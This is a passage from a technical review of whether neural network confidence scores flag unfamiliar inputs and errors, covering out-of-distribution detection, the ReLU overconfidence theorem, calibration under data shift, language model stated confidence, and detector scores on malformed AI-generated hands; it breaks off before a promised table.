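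One test used pictures of striped surfaces from a collection of textures as unfamiliar inputs with low uncertainty. Every logit-based score tested performed about as well as guessing. A standard convolutional network often gave these pictures very high confidence, even though "striped" is not an ImageNet class. This is probably because stripes help identify some ImageNet classes, such as zebras and tigers, so a striped surface can strongly activate features that matter for those classes.

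Li and colleagues measured how common such errors are by testing 14 networks on ImageNet-OOD, the textures and iNaturalist. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet photographs, MSP also accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar pictures. Three other scores computed from the logits each accepted more than 60% on average. Larger networks trained on more data did better. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP accepted 83% of the unfamiliar pictures with the smallest convolutional network and 56% with the largest transformer.

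A score with no information would have accepted 95% of the unfamiliar pictures, so confidence did carry some information about unfamiliarity. Confidence is not guaranteed to drop on unfamiliar inputs, but it may still drop in many cases. The size of the drop depends on whether the features that separate the known classes from each other also happen to separate them from everything else. This is more likely when the network has learned many varied classes than when it has learned only two, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks.

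Li and colleagues found the same problem in text, using BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96% accurate on its own test data, which covers many genres. They then gave it sentence pairs based on image captions (SNLI) and on questions about Wikipedia text (QNLI). On SNLI, all four logit-based scores accepted at least 95% of the new pairs as familiar, which is no better than guessing. For QNLI, the paper's text gives a figure above 92%, but its results table lists 83% to 88%.

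The SNLI result is weaker evidence against using confidence as a warning sign than it appears, because SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, and BART may well have classified many of the captions correctly. High confidence would have been appropriate for those captions. A confidence monitor would have failed to detect the new source of text, but it might have done better at detecting wrong answers.

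### Why confidence approaches 1 far from the data

Unfamiliar inputs can also be far outside the range of values in the training data. As inputs move further from that range, the confidence of a large family of networks eventually rises towards certainty. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

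The proof begins with what such a network computes. For any given input, each unit is either on, passing its input along unchanged, or off. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants. Each logit is then a linear function of the input plus a constant:

$$z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + b_k$$

Here $v_k$ is a list of weights, one for each input value, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Networks of this kind are called piecewise linear because $v_k$ and $b_k$ change only when some unit switches on or off.

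A network has a finite number of units, so its units can form only finitely many on-off patterns. These patterns divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in the region never leaves it.

Take any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $a$. The points $ax$ lie on a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, so the ray can't leave one and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

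From that point on, the weights and constants are fixed, and the logit for class $k$ is $a(v_k \cdot x) + b_k$. The class with the largest value of $v_k \cdot x$ must eventually come out on top. Call it class 1. Its lead over any other class $k$ is

$$g_k(a) = a\,(v_1 \cdot x - v_k \cdot x) + (b_1 - b_k)$$

The first bracket is positive, so the lead grows in proportion to $a$, while the second bracket stays constant. The confidence is

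$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq 1} e^{-g_k(a)}}$$

As $a$ grows, every term in the sum shrinks towards zero and the confidence tends to 1.

With two classes there is only one gap to follow. If it is $0.5a + 1$, the confidence changes as follows:

| Scale *a* | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 20 | 11 | 0.99998 |

In the earlier example, the unfamiliar animal produced weaker activations, which shrank the logits and lowered confidence. Here, larger input values increase the logits and raise confidence, even though the input doesn't resemble any class more closely than before.

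Confidence need not rise steadily as $a$ grows. If the gap is $0.5a - 2$ instead, the network favors the other class at $a = 1$, with confidence 0.82. Confidence then falls to 0.50 at $a = 4$, where the gap is zero, and rises to 0.95 at $a = 10$. Someone who tested only up to $a = 4$ would get the impression that the network becomes less confident as inputs get stranger.

The theorem has two exceptions. The first is when two classes have identical weights in the final region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable for a normally trained network. The second is an exact tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$, which affects almost no directions. Otherwise the theorem holds for any training data. Dividing all the logits by a fixed number, a common way to soften confidence, only delays the effect, because the gap between the largest logit and the others still grows without limit.

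Some other designs become less confident far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that measure the input's closeness to individual training examples. Far from all the examples, every term is nearly zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the probability is spread almost evenly over the classes. Hein and colleagues also proved this, which shows that rising confidence far from the data results from a network's design and is not necessary for classification.

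### Where the theorem applies

Pixel values have a fixed range, usually written as 0 to 1, so an image can't be infinitely far from the training images. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore doesn't by itself describe real images. An AI-generated picture of a malformed hand has pixel values in the same range as any photograph, and there is no reason to think it is especially far from the training images.

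The scaling method used in the proof can still produce overconfident answers on images with valid pixel values. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied their pixel values until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for a classifier of house numbers. Most of the resulting values were outside the valid range, so the researchers moved them to the nearest valid ones. Even then, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images received more than 95% confidence. These images were not typical, though, since at a factor of 8.1 about seven in eight pixel values end up at the maximum.

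Values in medical records and other tables of numbers often have no comparable limit. A blood pressure entered with a misplaced decimal point can be ten times too large. In *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024) simulated errors of this kind by multiplying a single variable by factors of 10 to 1,000 in three medical datasets and by factors of 2 to 4 in two others. Earlier theoretical work had shown that, under certain conditions, scaling even one variable can push a ReLU network's confidence towards 1.

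This type of overconfidence provably requires at least one extremely large activation just before the last layer, which a monitor can check for. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues added a penalty for activations above the normal range, MSP's AUROC for detecting the altered records improved by 45.6% on average across the five datasets. A monitor that checked only for weak activations would have missed these records, because their activations were too strong.

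The theorem also excludes many newer networks. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalization rescales the activations for each input separately, which keeps the logits bounded. Transformers normally use it, so their confidence can't rise all the way to 1 as inputs move farther from the training data. Batch normalization, which is common in convolutional networks, bases its rescaling on the training data, so the logits for a sufficiently distant input can still grow without limit.

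Bounded logits offer only weak protection, however. If the largest possible gap between two classes' logits is 10, the confidence can still reach 0.99995. Layer normalization rules out the limit in the theorem, but it doesn't make confidence fall on unfamiliar inputs.

### Images found by searching for high confidence

Before this theory existed, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed that classifiers could be very confident about images that people could not recognize. They used AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, and a small network trained on handwritten digits. Their program imitated evolution by making random changes to a population of images, giving each one to the classifier and keeping any image that raised the highest confidence found so far for some class.

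Every run took fewer than 50 generations to find images for all ten digits that the digit classifier labeled with at least 99.99% confidence. Some looked like static and others like abstract patterns, but none looked like digits.

ImageNet was harder when the program changed individual pixels. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was about 22%, although images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached at least 99%. A pattern generator that favors symmetry and repetition produced images with a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs. Many of these images contained a distinctive feature of their target class, such as the red stitching of a baseball on a white background.

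Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, so the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that real examples occupy. An image in that region that is far from any boundary with another class can get high confidence without resembling a real example. Their suggestion anticipated both the later theorem and the distinction between class uncertainty and unfamiliarity.

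Adding the strange images to the training data as a class of their own did not make the digit classifier harder to fool, even after 15 rounds of retraining. The same method worked much better for ImageNet, where the median confidence for newly evolved images fell from 88% to 12%. Even when the search required high average confidence from three different networks, it found images for 231 classes with at least 90% confidence.

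*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) tested a threshold on softmax confidence and reported that it made unknown objects somewhat easier to reject but did not solve the problem of fooling images.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the networks are old and the images came from a search designed to maximize confidence. They show that such images exist, but not that an ordinary image generator often produces them. The danger would be greater if a developer tuned a generator to raise a particular classifier's confidence, because the tuning would be the same kind of search.

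### Training for low confidence far away

Developers can train a classifier to be less confident on inputs far from its training data, where ordinary training may leave confidence uncontrolled. Hein and colleagues tested two ways of doing so. In the simpler one, called CEDA, half of each training batch consists of noise images, and training penalizes the network for favoring any class on them. The penalty is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability.

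CEDA lowers confidence only on the kinds of noise used in training, and small changes to a noise image can restore high confidence. The second method, ACET, therefore searches near each noise image for the version with the highest confidence and trains the network to lower its confidence there.

The table shows average confidence for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10:

| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
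|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Both methods lowered confidence on ordinary noise to 10%, the minimum possible with ten classes. They also lowered it on house numbers, which neither method had used in training. Confidence hardly changed on classrooms and CIFAR-100, which look more like the training images, and the AUROC for telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 remained about 0.85.

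Across the four training datasets, the methods raised the error rate by at most 0.8 percentage points, and ACET slightly lowered it on CIFAR-10. ACET requires much more computation because it takes 40 search steps for each batch of noise images. The methods also depend on a choice of noise, and other choices can have side effects. In a test by Li and colleagues, outlier exposure, which uses real unfamiliar pictures instead of noise, reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

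Neither CEDA nor ACET offers a guarantee, because the networks are still piecewise linear and the theorem still applies. ACET usually moves the overconfident region further away. The median factor by which noise had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. After the researchers moved the scaled values back into the valid range, the share of images with more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but was still 50.2% for the house-number classifier.

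Guaranteeing lower confidence on inputs far from the training data requires changing the network. Rashid and colleagues add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs and compute its logit from the squares of the features, with positive weights. The other logits grow only in proportion to the features, so the extra one must eventually overtake them as the features get larger.

In the earlier two-class example, let the logits be $0.5a + 1$ and 0, and give the extra class a logit of $0.05a^2 - 3$. At $a = 1$, the first class has a probability of 0.81, almost the same as before. At $a = 10$, its probability is still 0.98, because its logit is 6 and the extra class's is only 2. At $a = 20$, the extra logit is 17 against 11, and the first class's probability drops to 0.002. The guarantee applies only when $a$ is large enough, and confidence can stay high over a range of smaller values.

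For ReLU networks, Rashid and colleagues proved that the extra class gets the highest score far enough along almost every ray. There is no such proof for inputs closer to the training data, so they train the extra class on a separate collection of unfamiliar examples. How well it works there depends on how closely those examples resemble the inputs the network later receives. To catch six-fingered hands, a developer would probably have to include malformed hands in that collection.

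## Calibration when the data change

A developer who sends every answer below 80% confidence to a human reviewer assumes that 80% confidence still corresponds to the accuracy measured in past tests. If the inputs change, answers with 80% confidence may be right much less often, even though the classifier and the threshold stay the same. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is therefore a separate concern from whether confidence falls when the inputs change.

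### Measuring the mismatch

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the total number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, which fall into three bins:

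| Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.095. The classifier is overconfident in the first two bins, where its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident in the third. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so many papers also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is 0.825 − 0.75 = 0.075 here. ECE also depends somewhat on how researchers choose the bins.

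### Temperature scaling

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported that the deep networks of the time were badly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an old five-layer design. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising the network's confidence.

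Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$\text{confidence} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. With $T = 2$, the logits 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and confidence falls from 0.94 to 0.74. The top class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose the $T$ that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels on data they kept out of training.

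Adjusting confidence with this single number reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. The ECE fell from 5.5% to 1.9% for a large ImageNet network and from 8.0% to 4.1% for a classifier of newsgroup posts. In all these tests, the data used to fit the temperature came from the same source as the test data.

### Good calibration with no warning signal

A classifier that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero. But its confidence can't warn of errors, because wrong answers get the same confidence as right ones. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, which counts as half a win, so the AUROC is 0.5.

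The opposite can also happen. For example, the digit classifier was far too confident about random noise, but it was usually even more confident about real digits.

With two classes, temperature scaling can't improve the ranking at all. If the logits differ by $d$, the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

and a larger $d$ means higher confidence at any temperature. Consider a guard model with the classes safe and unsafe. The replies that score below 0.80 at $T = 1$ are exactly those that score below 0.67 at $T = 2$. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove the general rule that AUROC stays the same under any rescaling in which a higher old score always gives a higher new one. A test in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) illustrates it: temperature scaling moved the ECE from 0.035 to 0.043, which is worse, and left the AUROC at 0.722.

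With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives an example in which the first input has confidence 0.576 and the second 0.512 at $T = 1$, but 0.411 and 0.428 at $T = 3$. Logits of 1, 0 and 0 for the first input and 3, 2.9 and 0 for the second produce these figures. For the first input, both lower-scoring classes are moderately close to the top class, and raising the temperature increases the probability of both. The second input has one distant class and one very close to the top, whose probability was already near its maximum, so its confidence falls less.

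Such changes seldom matter much. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), temperature scaling slightly improved AUROC, while several more flexible calibration methods consistently lowered it.

### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether models stay calibrated when the data change. They distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as adding blur or noise, at five strengths each, which gave 80 altered versions of each test set. They also randomly replaced category values in a dataset used to predict clicks on online advertisements.

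They compared ordinary networks with temperature scaling and with ensembles, which average the probabilities from several networks (ten in this case) that start from different random weights. Accuracy fell as the distortions grew stronger, and calibration deteriorated with it, whatever the method. The table shows the ECE for the median altered version and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded:

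| Data | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Advertisements, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Advertisements, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling still helped on images, though much less under strong distortion, and it made results slightly worse on advertisements. Ensembles were clearly best on images, and combining five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network didn't produce a similar gain, so the advantage probably doesn't come from size alone.

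Even ensembles made many confident mistakes on entirely new classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from 10 kinds of bacteria, then added 60 unknown kinds at test time. With the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were right.

### Newer image models

Some newer image models are underconfident on familiar data. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found this on ImageNet in three recent designs with extensive pretraining: ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094 against 0.038.

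When Hekler and colleagues distorted the images, the ECE of the newer models fell. The models had been underconfident, and their confidence then fell less than their accuracy, so the two errors partly cancelled out. The lower ECE is therefore not necessarily a strength. Suppose a model has 86% accuracy and 77% average confidence, and noise reduces these to 70% and 68%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 2, even though accuracy has fallen by 16 points and confidence by only 9.

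Temperature scaling can worsen calibration for the same reason. If the developer had first raised confidence on clean images to 86%, the noise might have lowered it to 78%, which is 8 points too high. For EVA, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at the second-strongest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the strongest.

The underconfidence may depend on pretraining data that resemble the task. After Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to photographs of skin lesions, calibration in every design got worse with stronger distortion, as it had in older networks. CLIP and SigLIP, which classify a picture by comparing it with text descriptions, are underconfident in a different way. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes their raw probabilities as nearly uniform, so they need rescaling before they can serve as confidence scores.

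Satellite images produced a much worse result. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 frozen image encoders, nearly all of them pretrained. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderate simulated cloud and 15% under the heaviest. Moderate cloud raised the ECE from 0.034 to 0.400 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.038 to 0.241 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images left the moderate-cloud figures slightly higher, at 0.403 and 0.251.

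Confidence also became worse at ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct. On clear images, rejecting the least confident 10% of answers raised the accuracy of the rest, but this gain shrank to nothing under heavier cloud. A better temperature therefore would not have made these classifiers' confidence useful for filtering out mistakes.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results for pretraining. It covers 420 models and eight tasks with real changes in the data, such as new hospital scanners or camera locations. Models adapted from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles remained among the best remedies. But measures that improved calibration on changed data often worsened it on the original data.

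### Clean pictures of something new

Blur and cloud visibly degrade a picture. An AI-generated image with a defect may be perfectly sharp, so a test in which only the content changes is more informative here. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to recognize broad categories from some of their subtypes, then tested them on subtypes missing from the training data. The right answer was still one of the known categories. A standard convolutional network gave these results on familiar and new subtypes:

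| Dataset | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 0.025 → 0.217 |
| Living things, 17 categories | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 0.045 → 0.276 |
| Man-made objects, 26 categories | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 0.044 → 0.265 |
| iNaturalist, 25 categories | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 0.103 → 0.193 |

Su and colleagues then distorted pictures of the familiar subtypes until accuracy fell as much as it had on new subtypes. On average, distortion lowered confidence by 17.3 points, while new subtypes lowered it by only 9.9. The networks evidently responded more to poor image quality than to unfamiliar content. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well on new subtypes. The AUROC dropped by 0.15 to 0.18 on most datasets and by 0.05 on iNaturalist.

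These networks were not pretrained, and pretraining would have reduced their overconfidence without removing it. Su and colleagues also did not test malformed objects. But a sharp picture of a hand with six fingers is more like a new subtype than a blurred photograph, so the drop in confidence is probably closer to the smaller one seen with new subtypes.

### Language models

Most recent calibration tests of language models use stated confidence, a number the model writes in its reply, rather than a softmax probability. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on several sets of questions. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. Most models were overconfident on hard logic questions but underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

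To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues had the models guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true chance came from life tables. For the hardest version, the models stated a chance of 34.2% on average, when the true chance was 9.6%. Models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated overall, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

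Michael and colleagues point to an explanation from research on people. If confidence responds only partly to difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The image results fit this explanation, since confidence usually fell when the task got harder, but by less than accuracy did.

Agents that carry out tasks on a computer show this too. In *Blind Spots* (2026), language models estimated their chance of success from a task's description before starting. The average estimate was too high by 13 percentage points for the best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, and by 38 for the worst, Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, the estimates fell, but success rates fell further, and the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

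Some language models are underconfident, though. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them by the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random while stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 and was one of five models that did worse than random guessing at 25% confidence. A monitor therefore can't correct every model's stated confidence by subtracting the same amount.

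Part of the apparent effect of a change of language comes from differences in question difficulty. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared English with African languages in seven models. Confidence separated right from wrong answers better in English, but much of that advantage disappeared when the English questions were as hard as the African-language ones. On the hardest English questions, the models were often confidently wrong, and their ECE was 0.09 higher than in the African languages. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports results for calibration in one language and testing in another. The average error was 0.14 with token probabilities, which are the probabilities that a language model gives to pieces of text, and 0.08 with a method based on agreement between answers.

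### Why old labels cannot guarantee calibration

Temperature scaling learns how often answers with a given score were right in the past. If that relation changes, the scores alone may not reveal it. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two imaginary worlds.

Suppose a monitor cannot distinguish between new outputs and gives them all the same score. Consider two cases, one where a quarter of these outputs are correct and another where three quarters are. The old labelled data and the new unlabelled outputs are identical in both cases, so any method must give the outputs the same probability of being correct, $q$, in both. Its calibration error is then $|q - 0.25|$ in the first case and $|q - 0.75|$ in the second. Choosing $q = 0.5$ makes both errors 0.25, and any other choice makes one of them larger. No method can therefore guarantee an error below 0.25 without new labels or an assumption about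 what has stayed the same.

One such assumption is that the mix of inputs has changed but the chance of a correct answer for any given input has not. Developers can then give more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones. This works only if the old data contain such examples. When Afrin and Shihab moved between tasks such as mathematics, summaries and code, the old and new texts had so little in common that reweighting made no difference.

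Their experiments used language models to judge whether another model's answers were correct, and applied a correction fitted on one task to the judges' probabilities on another. A correction with two fitted parameters made the probabilities worse than no correction in 34% of cases, and temperature scaling did so in 13%. Fitting the temperature on just 16 labelled answers from the new task reduced the 13% to 9%. The average AUROC was 0.61 with or without temperature scaling, so the new labels improved the probabilities but not the judges' ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Most of these judges were small models.

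Thresholds meant to guarantee a maximum error rate have the same weakness. In *SCOPE* (2026), a threshold that limited a judge's errors to 10% on an easy benchmark allowed up to 20% on a harder one. A threshold set on a harder benchmark produced error rates of 3.5% to 6.7% on the easy one, but rejected more answers than necessary. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) found error rates several times the target after a similar move from easy to hard questions. Recalibrating with 25 labelled questions from the new set brought errors back within the limit, but the system then answered fewer questions.

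### A change in the stream and a flaw in one item

Average confidence over many outputs can reveal a change that no single score would show. If a share $\alpha$ of the outputs now comes from a new source, then

$$\text{fall in average confidence} = \alpha\,(c_0 - c_\star)$$

where $c_0$ is the average confidence on ordinary outputs and $c_\star$ the average on the new ones. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which concerns pretrained models for tables of data, proves that under certain assumptions this fall also tracks the loss of accuracy. One of the assumptions is that the model's confidence on the changed inputs matches how often it is right about them, which is often untrue.

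Suppose confidence on ordinary outputs averages 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a change affecting every output lowers the average to 0.67. Over 1,000 outputs, chance would typically move the average by only about 0.003, so the drop is clear. But the scores of old and new outputs overlap almost completely. If both follow a bell curve, the AUROC for telling them apart is only 0.58.

Suppose instead that 3% of outputs have a flaw that lowers their confidence by 0.10 on average. The AUROC for detecting the flawed ones is better, at 0.76, but the overall average falls by only 0.003, which is within chance variation. Someone monitoring only the average would miss these flaws, however serious they were.

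A fall in average confidence doesn't identify the bad outputs either, or show that there are any, since users may have started asking harder questions. Average confidence can also fall only modestly when accuracy falls a lot. In the iNaturalist test by Su and colleagues, average confidence fell by less than 4 points while accuracy fell by almost 13. Under the heaviest cloud in the satellite tests, two of the pretrained encoders had an ECE of about 0.7, so their average confidence must have been around 0.7 or higher even though most of their answers were wrong.

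## Malformed images: does detection confidence fall?

Detection confidence is the score that an object or keypoint detector assigns to something it detects, such as a hand. In a direct test on AI-generated pictures, average confidence was slightly lower for malformed people than for well-formed ones, but it stayed relatively high for malformed hands and faces. Models trained to recognize defects are more useful, though they also make many mistakes.

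### How a detector computes its score

An object detector examines many regions of a picture and computes a logit in each region for every class it knows. In many designs, a sigmoid function then turns each logit into a score separately:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_k}}$$

Logits of 0, 2 and 4 give scores of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores don't have to add up to 1, so a patch of bare wall can score near zero for every class. The detector discards regions that score below a threshold. If several overlapping regions seem to show the same object, the detector usually keeps only the one with the highest score.

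The detector learns to give high scores to regions that people have labelled as hands and low scores to everything else. Its score therefore measures whether a hand is present, and little in its training teaches it to lower the score for a malformed hand. Ordinary photographs contain almost no six-fingered hands, and a detector that required five visible fingers would miss many real hands. *HandRefiner* notes that the number of visible fingers depends on the pose and the viewpoint.

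A keypoint detector locates joints. For each joint, it typically produces a map of where the joint is likely to be and reports the highest value in the map as that keypoint's confidence. MediaPipe, the hand-tracking software, first looks for palms and then places 21 keypoints on each hand, one at the wrist and four on each finger. It has no keypoint for a sixth finger and can still place all 21 on the rest of the hand.

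Models that estimate a hand's three-dimensional shape tend to fit a normal hand to an abnormal one. *HandRefiner* used such a model on 100 pictures with malformed hands, and 97 of the estimates had a palm with five fingers. This is useful for repair, because the estimate serves as a template for the new hand, but a monitor that inspected only the estimate would miss the defect.

Simple checks on the keypoints may not help either. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked whether all of a hand's keypoints lay inside the picture and whether every finger had some length. Among the hands MediaPipe detected, 94.7% of real hands passed, compared with 99.7% of hands that an image generator had altered by adding gloves, jewelry or tattoos. Nobody had labelled the altered hands as defective, but because they passed more often than real hands, the check is unlikely to be a sensitive test of anatomy.

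Detectors can also respond to things outside their classes if those things have the right features. In *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024) trained a pair of detectors, called HADM, to find malformed body parts. On real portraits, HADM reported the claws of the comic-book character Wolverine as an extra hand, with a score of 39%, and labelled a real hand in a black-and-white photograph as malformed, with a score of 88%. These are isolated examples, since HADM made only about one report for every nine real portraits. In the 2026 tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, MediaPipe's average confidence was high on the altered hands it found, which is broader evidence that unfamiliar appearance need not lower the score much.

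### A direct test on defective people

In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) expected detection confidence to be lower for malformed people. They generated 10,000 pictures of people with SDXL, an image generator released in 2023. Annotators marked each of ten body parts as good, bad or invisible. For example, a hand with an unusual number of fingers counted as bad.

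RTMDet, a person detector, had an average confidence of 0.86 on malformed people in images and 0.92 on defect-free ones. Confidence was lower for the malformed people, as expected, but Chen and colleagues found no clear threshold that separated the two groups. Confidence also depended on the person's pose and size, so a low score could simply mean that someone was crouching or far away.

They also tested a keypoint detector, RTMPose. Its confidence was generally low for keypoints on malformed arms and legs but remained relatively high for malformed hands and faces. This would fit the familiarity hypothesis if a badly drawn arm often loses its normal outline while a badly drawn hand keeps most of its usual features, though the test did not examine the cause. Even for arms and legs, keypoint detectors also produce low confidence when a joint is hidden, so a monitor may be unable to distinguish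 a malformed arm from one behind someone's back.

SDXL also failed most often on hands, so keypoint confidence was least informative about the most common defect. Chen and colleagues trained a separate model to recognize defects, and it classified 99% of SDXL's hands as defective, compared with 38% of arms and 40% of legs.

These results come from an old generator. Newer generators make fewer and subtler errors, and subtler errors would probably lower detection confidence even less.

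### What a gap of 0.06 is worth

The usefulness of a gap between two averages depends on how widely the individual scores vary. Chen and colleagues give no standard deviations, but a simple model shows what their averages could mean. Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, $\sigma$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{0.92 - 0.86}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

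where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. If $\sigma$ is 0.06, the AUROC is $\Phi(0.71)$, or 0.76.

An alarm that wrongly flags 5% of well-formed people needs a threshold 1.645 standard deviations below their average confidence score, which is 0.92 − 1.645 × 0.06, or about 0.82. Malformed people average 0.86, which is above that threshold. Only 26% of them score below it, so the alarm misses nearly three in four.

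The result depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation:

| Standard deviation | Threshold for 5% false alarms | AUROC | Defective people caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 64% |
| 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 26% |
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 15% |

With a standard deviation of 0.03, the same gap would make confidence a fairly good warning sign. A standard deviation that small seems unlikely, given that Chen and colleagues found no clear threshold. Bell curves are also only a rough approximation, because confidence can't exceed 1 and scores tend to cluster just below it.

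### Hand confidence as a measure of quality

Despite this weakness, several papers on generating better hands use MediaPipe's confidence as evidence of success. *Annotated Hands for Generative Models* (Yang, Gandhi and Turk, 2024) gave generators extra information about finger positions during training. *Hand1000* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained a generator on 1,000 pictures of each gesture. *MGHanD* (Eum, Choi and Kim, 2025) steered generation towards realistic hands.

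*Hand1000* justifies the measure by arguing that a higher score suggests the detector is more certain a region is a hand, which indicates a better hand. But greater certainty doesn't imply a better hand, because a detector can be certain that something is a hand and still have no information about how well formed it is.

The table compares average hand confidence with and without each paper's method:

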